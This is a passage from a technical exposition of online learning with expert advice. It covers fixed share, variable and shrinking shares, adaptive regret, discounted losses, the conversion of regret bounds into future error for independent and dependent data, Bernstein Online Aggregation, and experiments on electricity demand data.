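Fixed share makes exactly the same forecasts without listing the sequences. Its weight on expert i in round t is the combined weight of all sequences that use i in that round. The loss step multiplies the weights of all those sequences by the same factor. The share step then moves weight between experts according to the probabilities that the random process stays with its current expert or picks again.

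The table shows what happens on the stream with the break.

| Method, η = 1/2 | Loss, rounds 1–100 | Loss, rounds 101–200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | 0.5 | 98.0 | 98.5 |
| Always 0.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Fixed share, α = 1/199 | 0.5 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Fixed share, α = 0.05 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| One switch after round 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With α = 1/199, the second expert still has a weight of 0.006 at the break, and it overtakes the first ten rounds later. The regret bound for this α is 15.4, and the actual regret is 8.3.

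### Choosing the share

The bound is smallest when the share is m/(T − 1), the proportion of rounds in which the comparison sequence switches. For ten experts, 1,000 rounds and η = 1/2, the bounds are as follows.

| Switches | α = 0.001 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 24.7 | 215 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 38.5 | 224 |
| 10 | 191 | 163 | 305 |

Exponential weights has a bound of 4.6, and the row for no switches shows how much sharing raises that bound when the best expert never changes. The actual increase in loss can be much smaller. In the first half of the break example, sharing with α = 1/199 adds only about 0.01 to the loss. Sharing with α = 0.05 adds 0.4, but it recovers faster and so does better on this stream, although its bound is 29.1. A permanent weight of 6% on the wrong expert changes the forecast by 0.06, which adds less than 0.004 to the loss per round.

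Variable share, also from Herbster and Warmuth's paper, takes little weight from an expert in rounds where that expert's loss is small. For losses of at most 1, the regret is of order m ln N + m ln(L/m), where L is the total loss of the best sequence of experts with m switches. This bound does not grow with T if L stays the same.

The forecaster usually does not know m. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, analyse shares that shrink over time, using the original form of fixed share. With a share of 1/t in round t, the regret against any sequence with m switches is at most

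(1/η) × [ln N + m × ln(N − 1) + (m + 1) × ln T].

For ten switches in the setting of the table, this is 201, compared with 163 for the best constant share. A share of 1/t² falls faster and adds at most 2 ln 2 = 1.4 to the regret bound against a single expert, however long the run. But it gives a weaker bound when the best expert changes late. If one of ten experts becomes the best in round 500 and remains the best until round 1,000, the regret bound over that period is about 31, compared with 18 for a share of 1/t.

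Another option is to learn the share from the data. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* shows that the additional loss is the same as for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event. The method needs memory proportional to N × T. Hu's *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) keeps the form of the share update but lets a separate controller, such as a transformer, adjust the update's settings after each loss.

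These logarithmic bounds rely on averaging under squared loss. When losses are only bounded, *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) gives fixed share a guarantee of order √(T × m × ln(NT)), compared with m × ln(NT) for mixable losses.

### Regret over any stretch of time

Fixed share also has small regret over any stretch of consecutive rounds, compared with the best single expert on that stretch. Researchers call this adaptive regret. Suppose the stretch has L rounds and starts after round 1. Each expert has a weight of at least α/N at its start, and each of the L − 1 share steps inside the stretch leaves an expert at least the fraction 1 − α of its weight. The proof for exponential weights then gives

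regret on the stretch ≤ (1/η) × [ln(N/α) + (L − 1) × ln(1/(1 − α))].

In the break example with α = 1/199, the regret bound for rounds 101 to 200 is 13.0. Exponential weights has a regret of 98.0 over those rounds.

Adamskiy and colleagues compare two other ways to obtain such a guarantee. One adds a virtual copy of every expert in each round, and these copies make no forecasts before that round. The other starts a new run of exponential weights in each round and combines the runs, again with exponential weights. Both are fixed share with a share that changes over time.

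They also prove that no algorithm can improve on fixed share's local guarantees on every stretch when the forecaster's loss equals the exponential mixture of the experts' losses. Giving up all guarantees for an initial period would barely improve the later ones. The upper bounds carry over to squared loss, but they leave the matching lower bounds as an open problem.

The forecaster can also use the local bound to choose the share α. It picks a length L over which it wants to do well, and α = 1/L then minimises the bound. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, October 2026) uses this approach to combine prediction intervals, which should contain the outcome in a chosen proportion of rounds, here 90%.

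Their 343 experts use the same point forecast but different feedback rules for widening the interval after misses and narrowing it after successes. An expert's loss is the scaled width of its interval, plus a penalty if the interval misses the outcome. The method averages the experts' half-widths and updates the weights by fixed share. Over any stretch of L rounds, the regret of the mean loss against any one of the N experts is at most

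η × S + [ln(N/α) + 2αL]/η,

where S is the sum over the stretch of the weighted averages of the experts' squared losses. Minimising over α gives α = 1/(2L). The factor of 2 comes from a simplifying inequality in the proof, and without it the best share would be close to 1/L. For the learning rate, Liu and colleagues use

η = √((ln(2NL) + 1)/(L × V)),

where V = 1.3533 is a fixed estimate of the average squared loss. The table applies these formulas to 343 experts and gives the bound per round if this estimate is correct.

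| Window L | Share α | Learning rate η | Regret bound per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.299 | 0.81 |
| 168 (a week of hours) | 0.00298 | 0.236 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.143 | 0.39 |
| 672 (a week of quarter-hours) | 0.000744 | 0.124 | 0.34 |

An average squared loss of 1.3533 implies a mean loss of at most 1.16 per round, so an excess of 0.64 is a weak guarantee. The bound does not require independent or stationary data, and it holds even though the penalty for a miss depends on how often the combined interval has missed so far. But it limits the weighted average of the experts' losses, not the loss of the combined interval. The paper's result on whether that interval contains the outcome often enough requires a further assumption about the data and the experts.

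In simulations with abrupt changes, the combined intervals had an average width of 4.17, about 2% narrower than the 4.26 of one recommended rule. Both methods covered about 90% of outcomes overall, but the combination had lower coverage after an abrupt change. In the worst window of 500 rounds, it covered 87.3% of outcomes on average, compared with 88.8% for the single rule.

In *Score-based Change Point Detection via Tracking the Best of Infinitely Many Experts*, Markovich and Puchkin (2024) use fixed share to detect when the distribution of a stream changes. They build their test on a version of fixed share adapted to infinitely many experts and quadratic loss.

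### Returning to earlier experts

When the data alternate between a few regimes, the best expert may be one that was best before. Fixed share divides the redistributed weight equally among all N experts, so it has to identify a returning expert from scratch each time. Bousquet and Warmuth, answering a question from Yoav Freund, instead redistribute it according to the experts' weights in earlier rounds, so an expert that once did well keeps more weight than one that never did.

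The simplest version uses the average of all past weights, taken after the loss step. Another version gives recent rounds more influence, in inverse proportion to their age. If the comparison sequence switches m times among only n different experts, the regret of this second version is at most

(1/η) × [n × ln N + m × ln(1/α) + (T − 1 − m) × ln(1/(1 − α)) + m × ln((T − 1)(n − 1)/m) + m × ln ln(eT)].

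The bound now includes ln N once for each of the n experts instead of once per block. The last two terms are the added regret from having to find the right moment in the past.

Bousquet and Warmuth tested the methods on artificial data with 20,000 experts and 1,400 rounds. The best expert changed every 200 rounds, in the order 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2. Its expected squared loss was 0.0075 per round, compared with 0.083 for the others. Exponential weights learned to follow expert 1 and kept following it after the best expert changed. Fixed share recovered after every change at about the same speed, and mixing in past weights made the recovery faster whenever an earlier expert became the best again.

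The bounds do not predict this advantage. At the learning rate in the experiment, η = 2, and with the best constant share, the bound is 54 for fixed share and 59 for the method with past weights. The method with past weights has the better bound in a longer experiment with 21,000 rounds and 208 switches among nine experts, but only by about 3%.

Another experiment alternated between 200 rounds in which one expert was best and 50 rounds in which a second one was. Fixed share had a higher total loss than plain exponential weights, because 50 rounds were too few for the second expert to gain much weight among 20,000 experts. With past weights, the second expert started each of its short periods with more weight than it had at the start of the last. After five of these periods, it could regain its weight before the 50 rounds ended. This advantage depends on earlier best experts becoming best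 again. In a test that cycled through ten experts, fixed share had slightly lower loss than the method with past weights during the first cycle, when every expert was new.

Competing with a sequence that switches between combinations of experts is harder. Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*, study decisions described by d numbers, with exp-concave losses. Ignoring logarithmic factors, known efficient algorithms have regret of order d × m. Treating a fine grid of decisions as experts and using Bousquet and Warmuth's method would reduce this to n × d + m, but the number of grid points can be exponential in d. Assos and colleagues prove that, if a standard conjecture about detecting hidden structure in random hypergraphs is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can reach the lower rate in general, even when n = 2.

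### Discounting old losses

A different remedy is to let old losses fade. Choose a discount factor γ below 1, and after each round replace an expert's running total by

D(i,t) = γ × D(i,t−1) + latest loss.

The forecaster weights expert i in proportion to exp(−η × γ × D(i,t)) in the next round. Chernov and Zhdanov (2014), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Discounted Loss*, prove that after every round the forecaster's discounted loss then exceeds that of any expert by at most the familiar bound, (ln N)/η.

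With γ = 0.95, losses from more than a few dozen rounds ago have almost no effect. After discounting, a loss of 1 in every round adds up to at most 20, so no expert can fall more than 20 behind. In the break example, the second expert overtakes the first 14 rounds after the break, and would do so even if the first period had lasted 1,000 rounds. The total loss is 12.8.

The cost appears when nothing changes. Ordinary regret equals the latest discounted regret plus 1 − γ times the sum of the discounted regrets after all earlier rounds. The theorem therefore implies an ordinary regret of at most

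(ln N)/η × [1 + (1 − γ) × (T − 1)].

For ten experts, 1,000 rounds and η = 1/2, the bound is 51 at γ = 0.99 and 235 at γ = 0.95. Always forecasting 0.5 guarantees a bound of 250 without using any experts.

The discount factor may also change from round to round. Chernov and Zhdanov suggest keeping it at 1 most of the time and lowering it sharply at critical moments. They call these drops "mild restarts". This suits a forecaster who knows when conditions have changed, for instance because a sensor was replaced, while fixed share does not need that information.

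### Pools that gain experts

After a change, the best forecaster may be a new model, such as one trained only on recent data. Mourtada and Maillard extend their method described earlier, which lets experts join during the run, to sequences of experts. The extension uses shares that shrink like 1/t.

Suppose the pool starts with one expert and gains one in each later round. The regret against a sequence with m switches is then at most

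(1/η) × [2 ln T + the sum of ln t over all switches + the sum of ln t over switches to older experts],

where t is the round of the switch. A switch to an expert that has just joined thus adds ln t to the bracket, and a switch to one already in the pool adds 2 ln t. With η = 1/2 and a single switch in round 500 of 1,000, the bound is 40 for a switch to the newcomer and 52 for a switch to an older expert.

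The forecaster doesn't need to know T or the number of switches. A third algorithm in the paper also takes advantage of cases where the best expert switches back to one of a small set of earlier experts. All of the algorithms use time and memory proportional to the number of experts present.

### When the best expert changes almost every round

Every switch adds to these bounds, so with enough switches they stop being useful. For ten experts and 1,000 rounds, always forecasting 0.5 has a bound of 250. Fixed share at η = 1/2 with the best constant share has a bound below this only for up to 16 switches, or about one every 60 rounds. Combining fixed share with the aggregating algorithm at η = 2 divides its bound by four and raises the limit to 87 switches.

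No algorithm can remove this limit entirely. Assos and colleagues divide the rounds into blocks and set the target for each block by flipping a fair coin. One expert always forecasts 0 and another always forecasts 1. Any forecaster loses at least 1/4 on average in the first round of each block, because it cannot predict the coin flip. Following the right expert in each block loses nothing, so the expected regret is at least a quarter of the number of blocks.

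If every block is a single round, the better expert changes in about half of all rounds, and the expected regret is at least T/4. Always forecasting 0.5 achieves exactly T/4. Fixed share, past weights, discounting and new experts cannot improve on this, because past rounds give no information about which expert will be right next.

Frequent changes in the best expert are harmless if some expert predicts the pattern in the outcomes, as the expert that repeated the last outcome did on the slowly alternating stream. When outcomes alternate every round, the better of the two constant experts also changes every round, but an expert that forecasts the opposite of the last outcome is wrong at most once.

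## From low past regret to low future error

A regret bound describes past rounds, but a user of forecasts mostly cares about future ones. Drawing conclusions about future rounds from the bound requires assumptions about how the data arise, and which assumptions are needed depends on what the user wants to claim.

| Claim about the forecaster | Assumptions besides bounded data |
|---|---|
| Its total loss on the rounds seen is close to the best expert's | None |
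| Its expected losses in each next round, given the past, add up to little more than the best expert's | The outcomes follow some probability distribution, with any kind of dependence |
| Its expected loss on new data from the same source is close to the best expert's | The source does not change, and distant observations are nearly independent |

The second and third claims differ because the past affects what happens next. In the autoregressive series described earlier, a value of 0.7 makes the next value 0.66 on average, while the long-run average is 0.5. An expert that always forecasts 0.7 then has an expected loss of 0.005 in the next round, against 0.029 for one that always forecasts 0.5. For a value in the distant future, the second expert does better, with an expected loss of 0.009 against 0.049 for the first.

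### Independent data: averaging the successive rules

With i.i.d. data, the second and third claims coincide. Suppose each observation is a pair (x, y), where x is the information available before the forecast. Each expert is a fixed formula that turns x into a forecast, and its error is its expected squared loss on a new pair. The excess error of a combined rule is its error minus that of the best expert.

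The weights at each point in a run define a forecasting rule, so a run over n observations produces n + 1 rules, including the one with equal weights at the start. If there were one more observation, each rule would forecast the pair that comes right after the data it was built from. That pair had no influence on the rule, so the expected loss in that round equals the rule's expected error.

At η = 1/2 and for data between 0 and 1, the n + 1 losses add up to at most the best expert's total plus 2 ln N. The average expected error of the n + 1 rules therefore exceeds the best expert's error by at most 2 ln N/(n + 1). By Jensen's inequality, a rule that averages all their forecasts does at least as well:

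expected excess error ≤ 2 ln N/(n + 1).

For ten experts and 1,000 observations, this is 0.0046. The extra observation appears only in the proof. The averaged rule is easy to compute, because averaging the forecasts of fixed experts is the same as averaging the weights. Mehta (2016), in *Fast rates with high probability in exp-concave statistical learning*, describes the same conversion for every mixable loss, with (ln N)/η in place of 2 ln N.

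The obvious weakness of the averaged rule is that the weights from early rounds stay in the average. Suppose one of two experts is always right and the other always misses by 1. After 100 observations, exponential weights at η = 1/2 gives the bad expert a weight of about 10⁻²², but its averaged weight is still 0.016. It would be more natural to use only the final weights.

### Using only the final weights

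The regret bound does not justify that choice, since it limits the sum of the losses and the last rule could be worse than the average one. Lecué and Mendelson (2013), in *On the optimality of the aggregate with exponential weights for low temperatures*, left open whether the final weights achieve an expected excess error of order (ln N)/n when η is a small enough constant. In July 2026, Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Aggregation with Exponential Weights is Optimal in Expectation*, proved that they do. If forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and b and η is at most 1/(4b²), then after n i.i.d. observations

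expected excess error of the final weights ≤ (ln N)/(η × (n + 1)).

With b = 1 and η = 1/4, the bound is 4 ln N/(n + 1), or 0.0092 for ten experts and 1,000 observations. This is twice the bound for the averaged rule because the theorem requires a learning rate half as large. Tsybakov showed in 2003 that the best possible worst-case excess is of order (ln N)/n, so no method can improve the order of either bound. The authors credit conversations with ChatGPT 5.5 for the idea of the proof.

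The proof takes n + 1 observations, removes each in turn, computes the exponential weights from the other n, and tests the resulting forecast on the one removed. Because the data are i.i.d., each of these n + 1 tests has the same expected loss as forecasting a new observation from n past ones. It is therefore enough to bound the average loss over the tests, and this bound holds for any fixed set of data.

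Let wⱼ be the weight of expert j computed from all n + 1 observations. Removing observation i multiplies this weight by exp(η × loss of expert j on observation i), before rescaling. The test therefore uses weights that lean towards the experts that did badly on the removed observation. The main step shows that this lean does limited harm. If η ≤ 1/(4b²), then

squared loss of the leaning average ≤ Σⱼ wⱼ × (loss of expert j on observation i).

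For example, suppose two experts have equal weights and forecast 0 and 1, with η = 1/4 and an outcome of 0. Removing this observation raises the second expert's weight from 0.5 to 0.562, so the test forecast is 0.562 and its loss is 0.316. This is below the mean loss of 0.5 on the right-hand side because averaging the forecasts reduces the loss by more than the shift in weight toward the second expert increases it.

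To prove the inequality in general, let v be the absolute error of an expert and r the root mean square of these errors under the weights wⱼ. The function exp(ηv²)/(v + r) never increases between 0 and b, provided that 2ηv(v + r) ≤ 1. Both v and r are at most b, so η ≤ 1/(4b²) guarantees this. It follows that

(v − r) × exp(ηv²) ≤ c × (v² − r²),

where c is the value of the function at v = r. Averaged with the weights wⱼ, the right-hand side is zero, because r² is the average of v². The leaning average of the absolute errors is therefore at most r. The error of the combined forecast is no larger than that, and squaring gives the inequality.

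Adding the n + 1 inequalities bounds the total test loss by Σⱼ wⱼLⱼ, where Lⱼ is the total loss of expert j on all observations. The entropy formula for exponential weights shows that this sum is at most L* + (ln N)/η. Dividing by n + 1 and taking expectations completes the proof.

Applying Jensen's inequality directly to the leaning weights would give a weaker bound. It would multiply the best expert's loss by exp(ηb²), which is 1.28 at η = 1/4, so the bound on the excess error would not shrink to zero as n grows.

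### Learning rates that are too small or too large

The bound (ln N)/(ηn) grows as η falls, and Høgsgaard and colleagues give an example in which the actual error also grows. Every outcome is 0, one expert forecasts 0, and the other N − 1 experts forecast the same small number a. With 1,000 experts, 10,000 observations and a = 0.08, the textbook rate √(8 ln N/n) is 0.074. At that rate, the other 999 experts hold about 89% of the final weight, and the excess error is 0.005. At η = 1/4, their combined weight is about 0.0001 and the excess error is negligible. If η shrinks to zero as n grows, the worst-case excess becomes arbitrarily large relative to (ln N)/n.

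A large η causes a different problem, which an example with two experts can show. Let each outcome be 1 with probability 0.504 and 0 otherwise. One expert always forecasts 1 and the other always forecasts 0, so the first has the smaller expected error, by 0.008. After 10,001 observations (an odd number, to rule out ties), the number of ones has a mean only 40 above half and a standard deviation of 50, so the worse expert has made fewer errors in about 21% of samples.

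| Rule after 10,001 observations | Expected excess error |
|---|---|
| Final weights, η = 1/4 | −0.0099 |
| Final weights, η = 1 | −0.0012 |
| Final weights, η = 2 | 0.0004 |
| Follow the leader | 0.0017 |

In most samples, one expert's cumulative loss is lower than the other's by dozens, and even η = 1/4 puts nearly all the weight on that expert. Occasionally the two losses are almost equal. The combined forecast is then close to 0.5, and its error is about 0.25 lower than either expert's. A small η widens the range of near-ties in which this happens, and the large reductions in error in those few samples outweigh the increases in the samples where the wrong expert leads. With a large η, the reductions are too rare to outweigh the increases.

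If the difference between the two experts shrinks like 1/√n, so does everything in the table, and at large η the expected excess is of order 1/√n instead of 1/n. Lecué and Mendelson proved that this happens with two experts for every η above some constant. It is not known whether it also happens at fixed rates between 1/4 and that unspecified constant.

### Good on average, poor in some samples

The expected value does not show how much the result varies between samples. In the example, the final weights at η = 1/4 have an excess error above 0.007 in about one sample in seven, although the theorem limits the expected excess to 0.0003. Both can be true because the excess can be strongly negative in other samples, which is possible only for a rule that can do better than every expert.

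Lecué and Mendelson show that this is a general weakness. Unless η is very small, some problem with two experts gives an excess error of at least order 1/√n with a probability that does not shrink as n grows. Høgsgaard and colleagues use a version of their example with many inferior experts to cover very small η, so no choice of η avoids the problem. Averaging the successive rules does not help either. Mehta reports Audibert's result that the averaged rule can also deviate by order √(ln(1/δ)/n) with probability δ.

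The problem can be worse with larger pools. Lecué and Mendelson construct a case with about √(n ln n) experts and a large η in which, for almost every sample, nearly all the weight goes to an expert whose error is too high by order 1/√n. They conclude that exponential weights should not be used for this task. The 2026 theorem resolves their doubt about the expected error at small fixed rates, but not their objection about individual samples.

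The difficulty disappears under a Bernstein condition, which requires that, for every expert, the mean squared difference between its loss and the best expert's is at most a constant C times the difference between their errors. An expert whose losses often differ from the best expert's must then have a clearly higher error, which makes it easy to detect. For any fixed η, the final weights then have an excess error of order (ln N)/n with high probability. In the coin example, the two losses always differ by 1 while the errors differ by 0.008, so C would have to be at least 125. If the difference between the errors kept shrinking as n grew, C would have to grow with n.

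### Bernstein Online Aggregation

A change to the weights removes the problem without such a condition. Wintenberger (2014), in *Optimal learning with Bernstein Online Aggregation*, adds a second term to the exponent. Let d be the difference between an expert's loss in the latest round and the mean loss. The update is

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−η × d − η² × d²).

The first term has the same effect as ordinary exponential weighting. The second term penalises an expert whose loss differs from the mean loss in either direction.

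The penalty matches a quantity in the conversion from past to future loss. Actual losses differ from expected losses by chance, and the size of the accumulated difference depends on the sum of d² over the run. If η × d never exceeds 1/2, the new weights have a regret against any expert of at most

(ln N)/η + η × (sum of that expert's d²).

Converting this to expected losses adds the sum of d² again and a term x/η, and the result holds with probability at least 1 − e⁻ˣ. Under squared loss, averaging the forecasts reduces the error in proportion to how far apart they are. If η is small enough, this reduction offsets the sums of d², leaving only terms of order (ln N + x)/η.

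For convex losses, Wintenberger also replaces the loss with its linear approximation at the combined forecast. Under squared loss, d is then 2(p − y)(f − p) for an expert that forecasts f when the combined forecast is p. In the coin example, the expert that forecasts 1 now has the larger d on average and loses weight whenever p is above 0.504, and gains weight whenever p is below it. The combined forecast therefore stays near 0.5 in nearly every sample, instead of moving to whichever expert leads.

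The averaged rule then has an excess error of at most

(2 ln N + 3x)/(η × (n + 1))

with probability at least 1 − 2e⁻ˣ. For data between 0 and 1, the theorem requires η to be at most about 1/55, so the constants are large. With ten experts and a probability of 95%, the bound falls below 0.01 only after about 86,000 observations. A further version gives each expert its own learning rate and does not need to know the range of the losses, but its constants are larger still and grow like ln ln n.

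| Rule after n independent observations | Expected excess error | Excess error with high probability |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the leader | up to order √((ln N)/n) | no better than order 1/√n |
| Final weights, η = 1/4 | at most 4 ln N/(n + 1) | no better than order 1/√n |
| Averaged weights, η = 1/2 | at most 2 ln N/(n + 1) | no better than order 1/√n |
| Bernstein Online Aggregation, averaged | order (ln N)/n | order (ln N)/n |

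Other methods also achieve the guarantee in the last row. Mehta lists two that solve an optimisation problem over the whole sample, and adds a third, based on exponential weights, with a bound of order (ln N + ln n)/n.

### Dependent data: the next round

The claim about next-round error survives any form of dependence. Fix an expert, and let e(t) be the expected difference between the forecaster's loss and the expert's loss in round t, given everything that happened before. The actual difference minus e(t) has mean zero, whatever the past looked like. Sums of such terms form a martingale, the mathematical model of a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The gambler may choose each bet in the light of all earlier results, but the expected gain from it is still zero. Taking expectations over the whole run therefore gives

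expected sum of e(t) = expected regret against this expert ≤ 2 ln N.

This needs neither independence nor mixing nor an unchanging distribution.

In a single run, the sum of e(t) can exceed the regret, because chance may have favoured the forecaster in the actual losses. Standard martingale inequalities limit this effect to order √T. With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, there is a 95% probability that the sum is at most about 108 against every expert at once, and 103 of that bound is the allowance for chance. Wintenberger's conversion replaces the worst-case √T with the observed sum of d², which the forecaster can compute and which is small when the forecaster and the expert have had similar losses. This conversion also places no condition on dependence, although the fast rate in the table above is proved only for i.i.d. data.

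These results limit a sum over many rounds but constrain any particular round very little. In the series with a break, exponential weights keeps following the old best expert for hundreds of rounds after the break, and in each of those rounds its expected loss is higher than the new best expert's. The bound on the sum still holds because the new best expert was worse by the same margin throughout the first half.

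### Dependent data: new observations from the same source

For the third claim, the next observation is no longer a fair test, because it resembles the data the forecaster has just learned from. If dependence fades, an observation k rounds later is almost a fair test, but regret measures each rule only on the next observation.

If an online algorithm is stable, meaning its rule changes little in k rounds, then the rule's loss on an observation k rounds later is close to the loss of the rule in use by then, which the regret bound covers. Agarwal and Duchi (2011), in *The Generalization Ability of Online Algorithms for Dependent Data*, use this idea to prove that suitably stable online algorithms perform well on unseen data from a mixing process, answering an open question from Cesa-Bianchi and co-authors. The data need not be stationary from the start, as long as their distribution converges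 to a stationary one.

For exponential weights and a stationary source, the argument takes a few steps. Let φ(k) be the most that any event up to today can change the probability of any event from k rounds ahead onwards. This is a stricter mixing coefficient than the one defined earlier, because it compares probabilities before and after learning that the first event happened. By the calculation used for delayed outcomes, k − 1 further losses change the total weight of any group of experts by at most η(k − 1)/4. The squared loss of the combined forecast then changes by at most η(k − 1)/2. Apart from a small term of (k − 1)/n, the expected excess error of the averaged rule is therefore at most

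(ln N)/(ηn) + η(k − 1)/2 + φ(k).

With the best η, the first two terms add up to √(2(k − 1) × (ln N)/n). This sum depends on the number of observations only through n/(k − 1), which acts as an effective sample size. If observations 21 rounds apart are nearly independent, a million observations count as 50,000.

Suppose φ(21) is 0.001. For ten experts and a million observations, the bound is 0.0106, compared with 0.0000046 for independent data. The smaller effective sample size accounts for only a factor of 20. The rest comes from the stability step, which uses the worst case for every change in the weights. To keep that worst case small, the learning rate has to shrink with n, and the excess error then falls like one over the square root of n. At η = 1/2, the middle term would be 5, making the bound useless.

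### When one expert is best on average

Mixing assumptions can also give better information about the regret itself, if one expert is clearly the best. Ballarin and colleagues study follow the leader and exponential weights with a decreasing learning rate in this setting, in a paper revised in October 2026. They make four assumptions:

1. All losses lie between 0 and 1.
2. The losses are stationary, so each expert's expected loss stays the same.
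3. The losses are mixing, and the coefficients φ(k) fall fast enough for their square roots to have a finite sum.
4. One expert has a smaller expected loss than all the others. The gap Δ is the difference between its expected loss and the second best.

The experts' losses may depend on one another in the same round. For follow the leader, the theorem also excludes ties for the lead after the first round. The expected regret over any number of rounds is then at most

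3 + 8θ × (ln N + 4)/Δ², where θ = 1 + 4 × (φ(1) + φ(2) + φ(3) + …).

If the experts' coefficients differ, θ is based on the largest sum. θ equals 1 for independent losses and grows as the dependence gets stronger or lasts longer.

The proof counts changes of leader, since with losses between 0 and 1 each change adds at most 1 to the regret. A change requires that the best expert is not leading just before or just after it. The chance that some other expert leads after t rounds is at most

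N × √e × exp(−tΔ²/(8θ)).

This bound is of little use until t reaches about 8θ × ln N/Δ², so the proof allows for a change in every round up to then. After that, the probabilities fall geometrically and together add only a constant. The logarithm of N therefore comes from the time needed to rule out the N − 1 inferior experts.

The same inequality supports a claim about error in a particular future round, which a bound on total regret does not. For 100 experts, Δ = 0.2 and θ = 3.67, the chance that follow-the-leader copies the wrong expert is below 1% after about 7,100 rounds. If the losses are independent, a sharper inequality gives the same guarantee after 460 rounds.

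Ballarin and colleagues prove a similar bound for decreasing learning rates of 2√(ln N/t). They measure dependence in the differences between each expert's losses and the best expert's. The largest term for small gaps is 16(4θ + 1)/Δ², while ln N is divided only by Δ, so a large pool matters less than it does for follow the leader. If the vectors of all experts' losses are i.i.d. over time, the bound improves to (5 ln N + 25)/Δ, and follow the leader has a comparable bound.

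Both theorems become uninformative as Δ approaches zero. Decreasing rates still have their worst-case regret guarantee of √(T ln N), but follow the leader has no such guarantee on arbitrary sequences.

### How large the bounds are

Ballarin and colleagues tested the theorems on artificial losses whose mixing coefficients they could bound. Each expert's loss followed an autoregressive process with persistence q, the correlation between its losses in consecutive rounds. There were 100 experts and 1,000 rounds. The best expert had an expected loss of 0.3, the second best 0.3 + Δ, and the remaining 98 had 0.4 + Δ. In this design, θ is at most 1 + 8q/(1 − 2q).

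The next table gives the theorem's bound for follow the leader at Δ = 0.2. The last column uses a second version of the bound that accounts for the variance of the losses, which is about 0.011 here.

| Persistence q | θ | Regret bound | Regret bound using the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,720 | 410 |
| 0.2 | 3.67 | 6,310 | 2,400 |
| 0.4 | 17 | 29,300 | 21,900 |
| 0.45 | 37 | 63,700 | 85,400 |

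Regret over 1,000 rounds cannot exceed 1,000, so only one entry is informative for a run of this length. But the bounds do not grow with T. At q = 0.2, a regret of 2,400 over a million rounds is 0.0024 per round. For decreasing rates at the same q and Δ, the better version of the bound is about 3,600.

The simulations used 500 runs for each combination of q and Δ. Raising the dependence parameter q from 0 to 0.45 had little effect on the average regret of either method, while the bounds rose steeply. Regret increased as the gap shrank, as the theorems suggest.

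Part of the explanation is that θ exaggerates the effect of this kind of dependence. At q = 0.45, the variance of a long sum of losses is 2.6 times what it would be for independent losses, but θ is 37. The test was also mild, because the method for bounding the mixing coefficients works only for q below 1/2, and even at q = 0.45 the correlation between losses five rounds apart is below 0.02. The results therefore do not show how the two methods behave under strong persistence, such as the 0.8 of the earlier autoregressive series.

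### Comparison with the assumption-free bound

For 100 experts under squared loss, exponential weights with η = 1/2 has regret of at most 2 ln 100 ≈ 9.2 on every sequence, without assuming a gap or mixing. The bounds in the table are hundreds of times larger, even though extra assumptions should normally improve a bound.

The theorems of Ballarin and colleagues bound the mean of the individual forecasts' losses, while the 2 ln N bound applies to the loss of the average forecast and relies on that loss being lower than the mean. Without that reduction, keeping regret below a constant requires both a gap in expected loss between the best forecaster and the others and dependence that fades over time.

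These theorems therefore don't improve the regret guarantee for squared loss with a known range when the forecaster can choose the learning rate. They are useful for losses such as absolute error, for which no constant bound holds on every sequence, and for follow the leader, which averages forecasts only when there is a tie.

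## Results on electricity, sport, financial and economic data

Low regret is of little use if a simpler rule forecasts better, so studies on real data compare exponential weights with three benchmarks, namely the best single expert, the best fixed mixture of experts and the simple average. Only the simple average is available to a forecaster in advance, because the other two can be identified only in hindsight. The hardest benchmark to beat differed between studies. On electricity data, the learning rates from worst-case bounds were far too low.

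### Experts that forecast only at times

Electricity companies use some models only in winter or only on working days. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues, 2012) studies pools in which only some experts are active in each round. Regret against an expert then counts only the rounds in which it was active.

One of their methods, adapted from a 1997 rule by Freund and others, leaves the weights of inactive experts unchanged. The forecaster averages the active experts' forecasts in proportion to their weights. After the outcome, it applies the usual exponential update to the active experts' weights, then rescales them to keep their total the same. Suppose experts A, B and C each have a weight of 1/3, η is 1/2 and C is inactive. If A has a loss of 0 and B has a loss of 1, A's weight rises to 0.415, B's falls to 0.252 and C's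 stays at 0.333.

For squared loss on data between 0 and 1, this method keeps the constant regret bound. The update multiplies an active expert's weight by exp(−η × its loss) and divides the result by the weighted average of these exponentials over the active experts. By the one-round inequality, that average is at most exp(−η × forecaster's loss). The forecaster's loss therefore exceeds the expert's by at most 1/η times the rise in the logarithm of the expert's weight. The weight starts at 1/N, stays the same while the expert is inactive and never exceeds 1, so the regret over the expert's active rounds is at most (ln N)/η. Devaine and colleagues instead use Hoeffding's lemma, which covers every bounded convex loss but adds a term that grows with T.

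### Electricity demand

Their first data set came from the Slovak branch of the French electricity company EDF. It contains forecasts from 35 experts, and the researchers did not know how those experts were constructed. They report results for one-day-ahead forecasts of demand between 11:00 and noon on 1,095 days.

The second data set covers French electricity demand on 320 days in 2007 and 2008, or 15,360 half-hours. Of its 24 experts, 15 are variants of one regression model, eight are variants of another, and one bases its forecasts on similar past days. The forecaster had to predict the next 24 hours at noon each day, so it could update the weights only once a day.

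The table shows root mean squared errors (the square root of the average squared loss). Median demand was 703 megawatts in Slovakia and 56 gigawatts in France.

| Forecast | Slovakia, megawatts | France, gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 31.1 | 0.724 |
| Best single expert | 30.4 | 0.782 |
| Best fixed mixture | 29.2 | 0.683 |
| Exponential weights, best rate in hindsight | 30.5 | 0.718 |
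| Exponential weights, rate tuned online | 30.7 | 0.724 |
| Gradient version, rate tuned online | 28.4 | 0.640 |
| Fixed share, tuned online | 27.8 | 0.658 |

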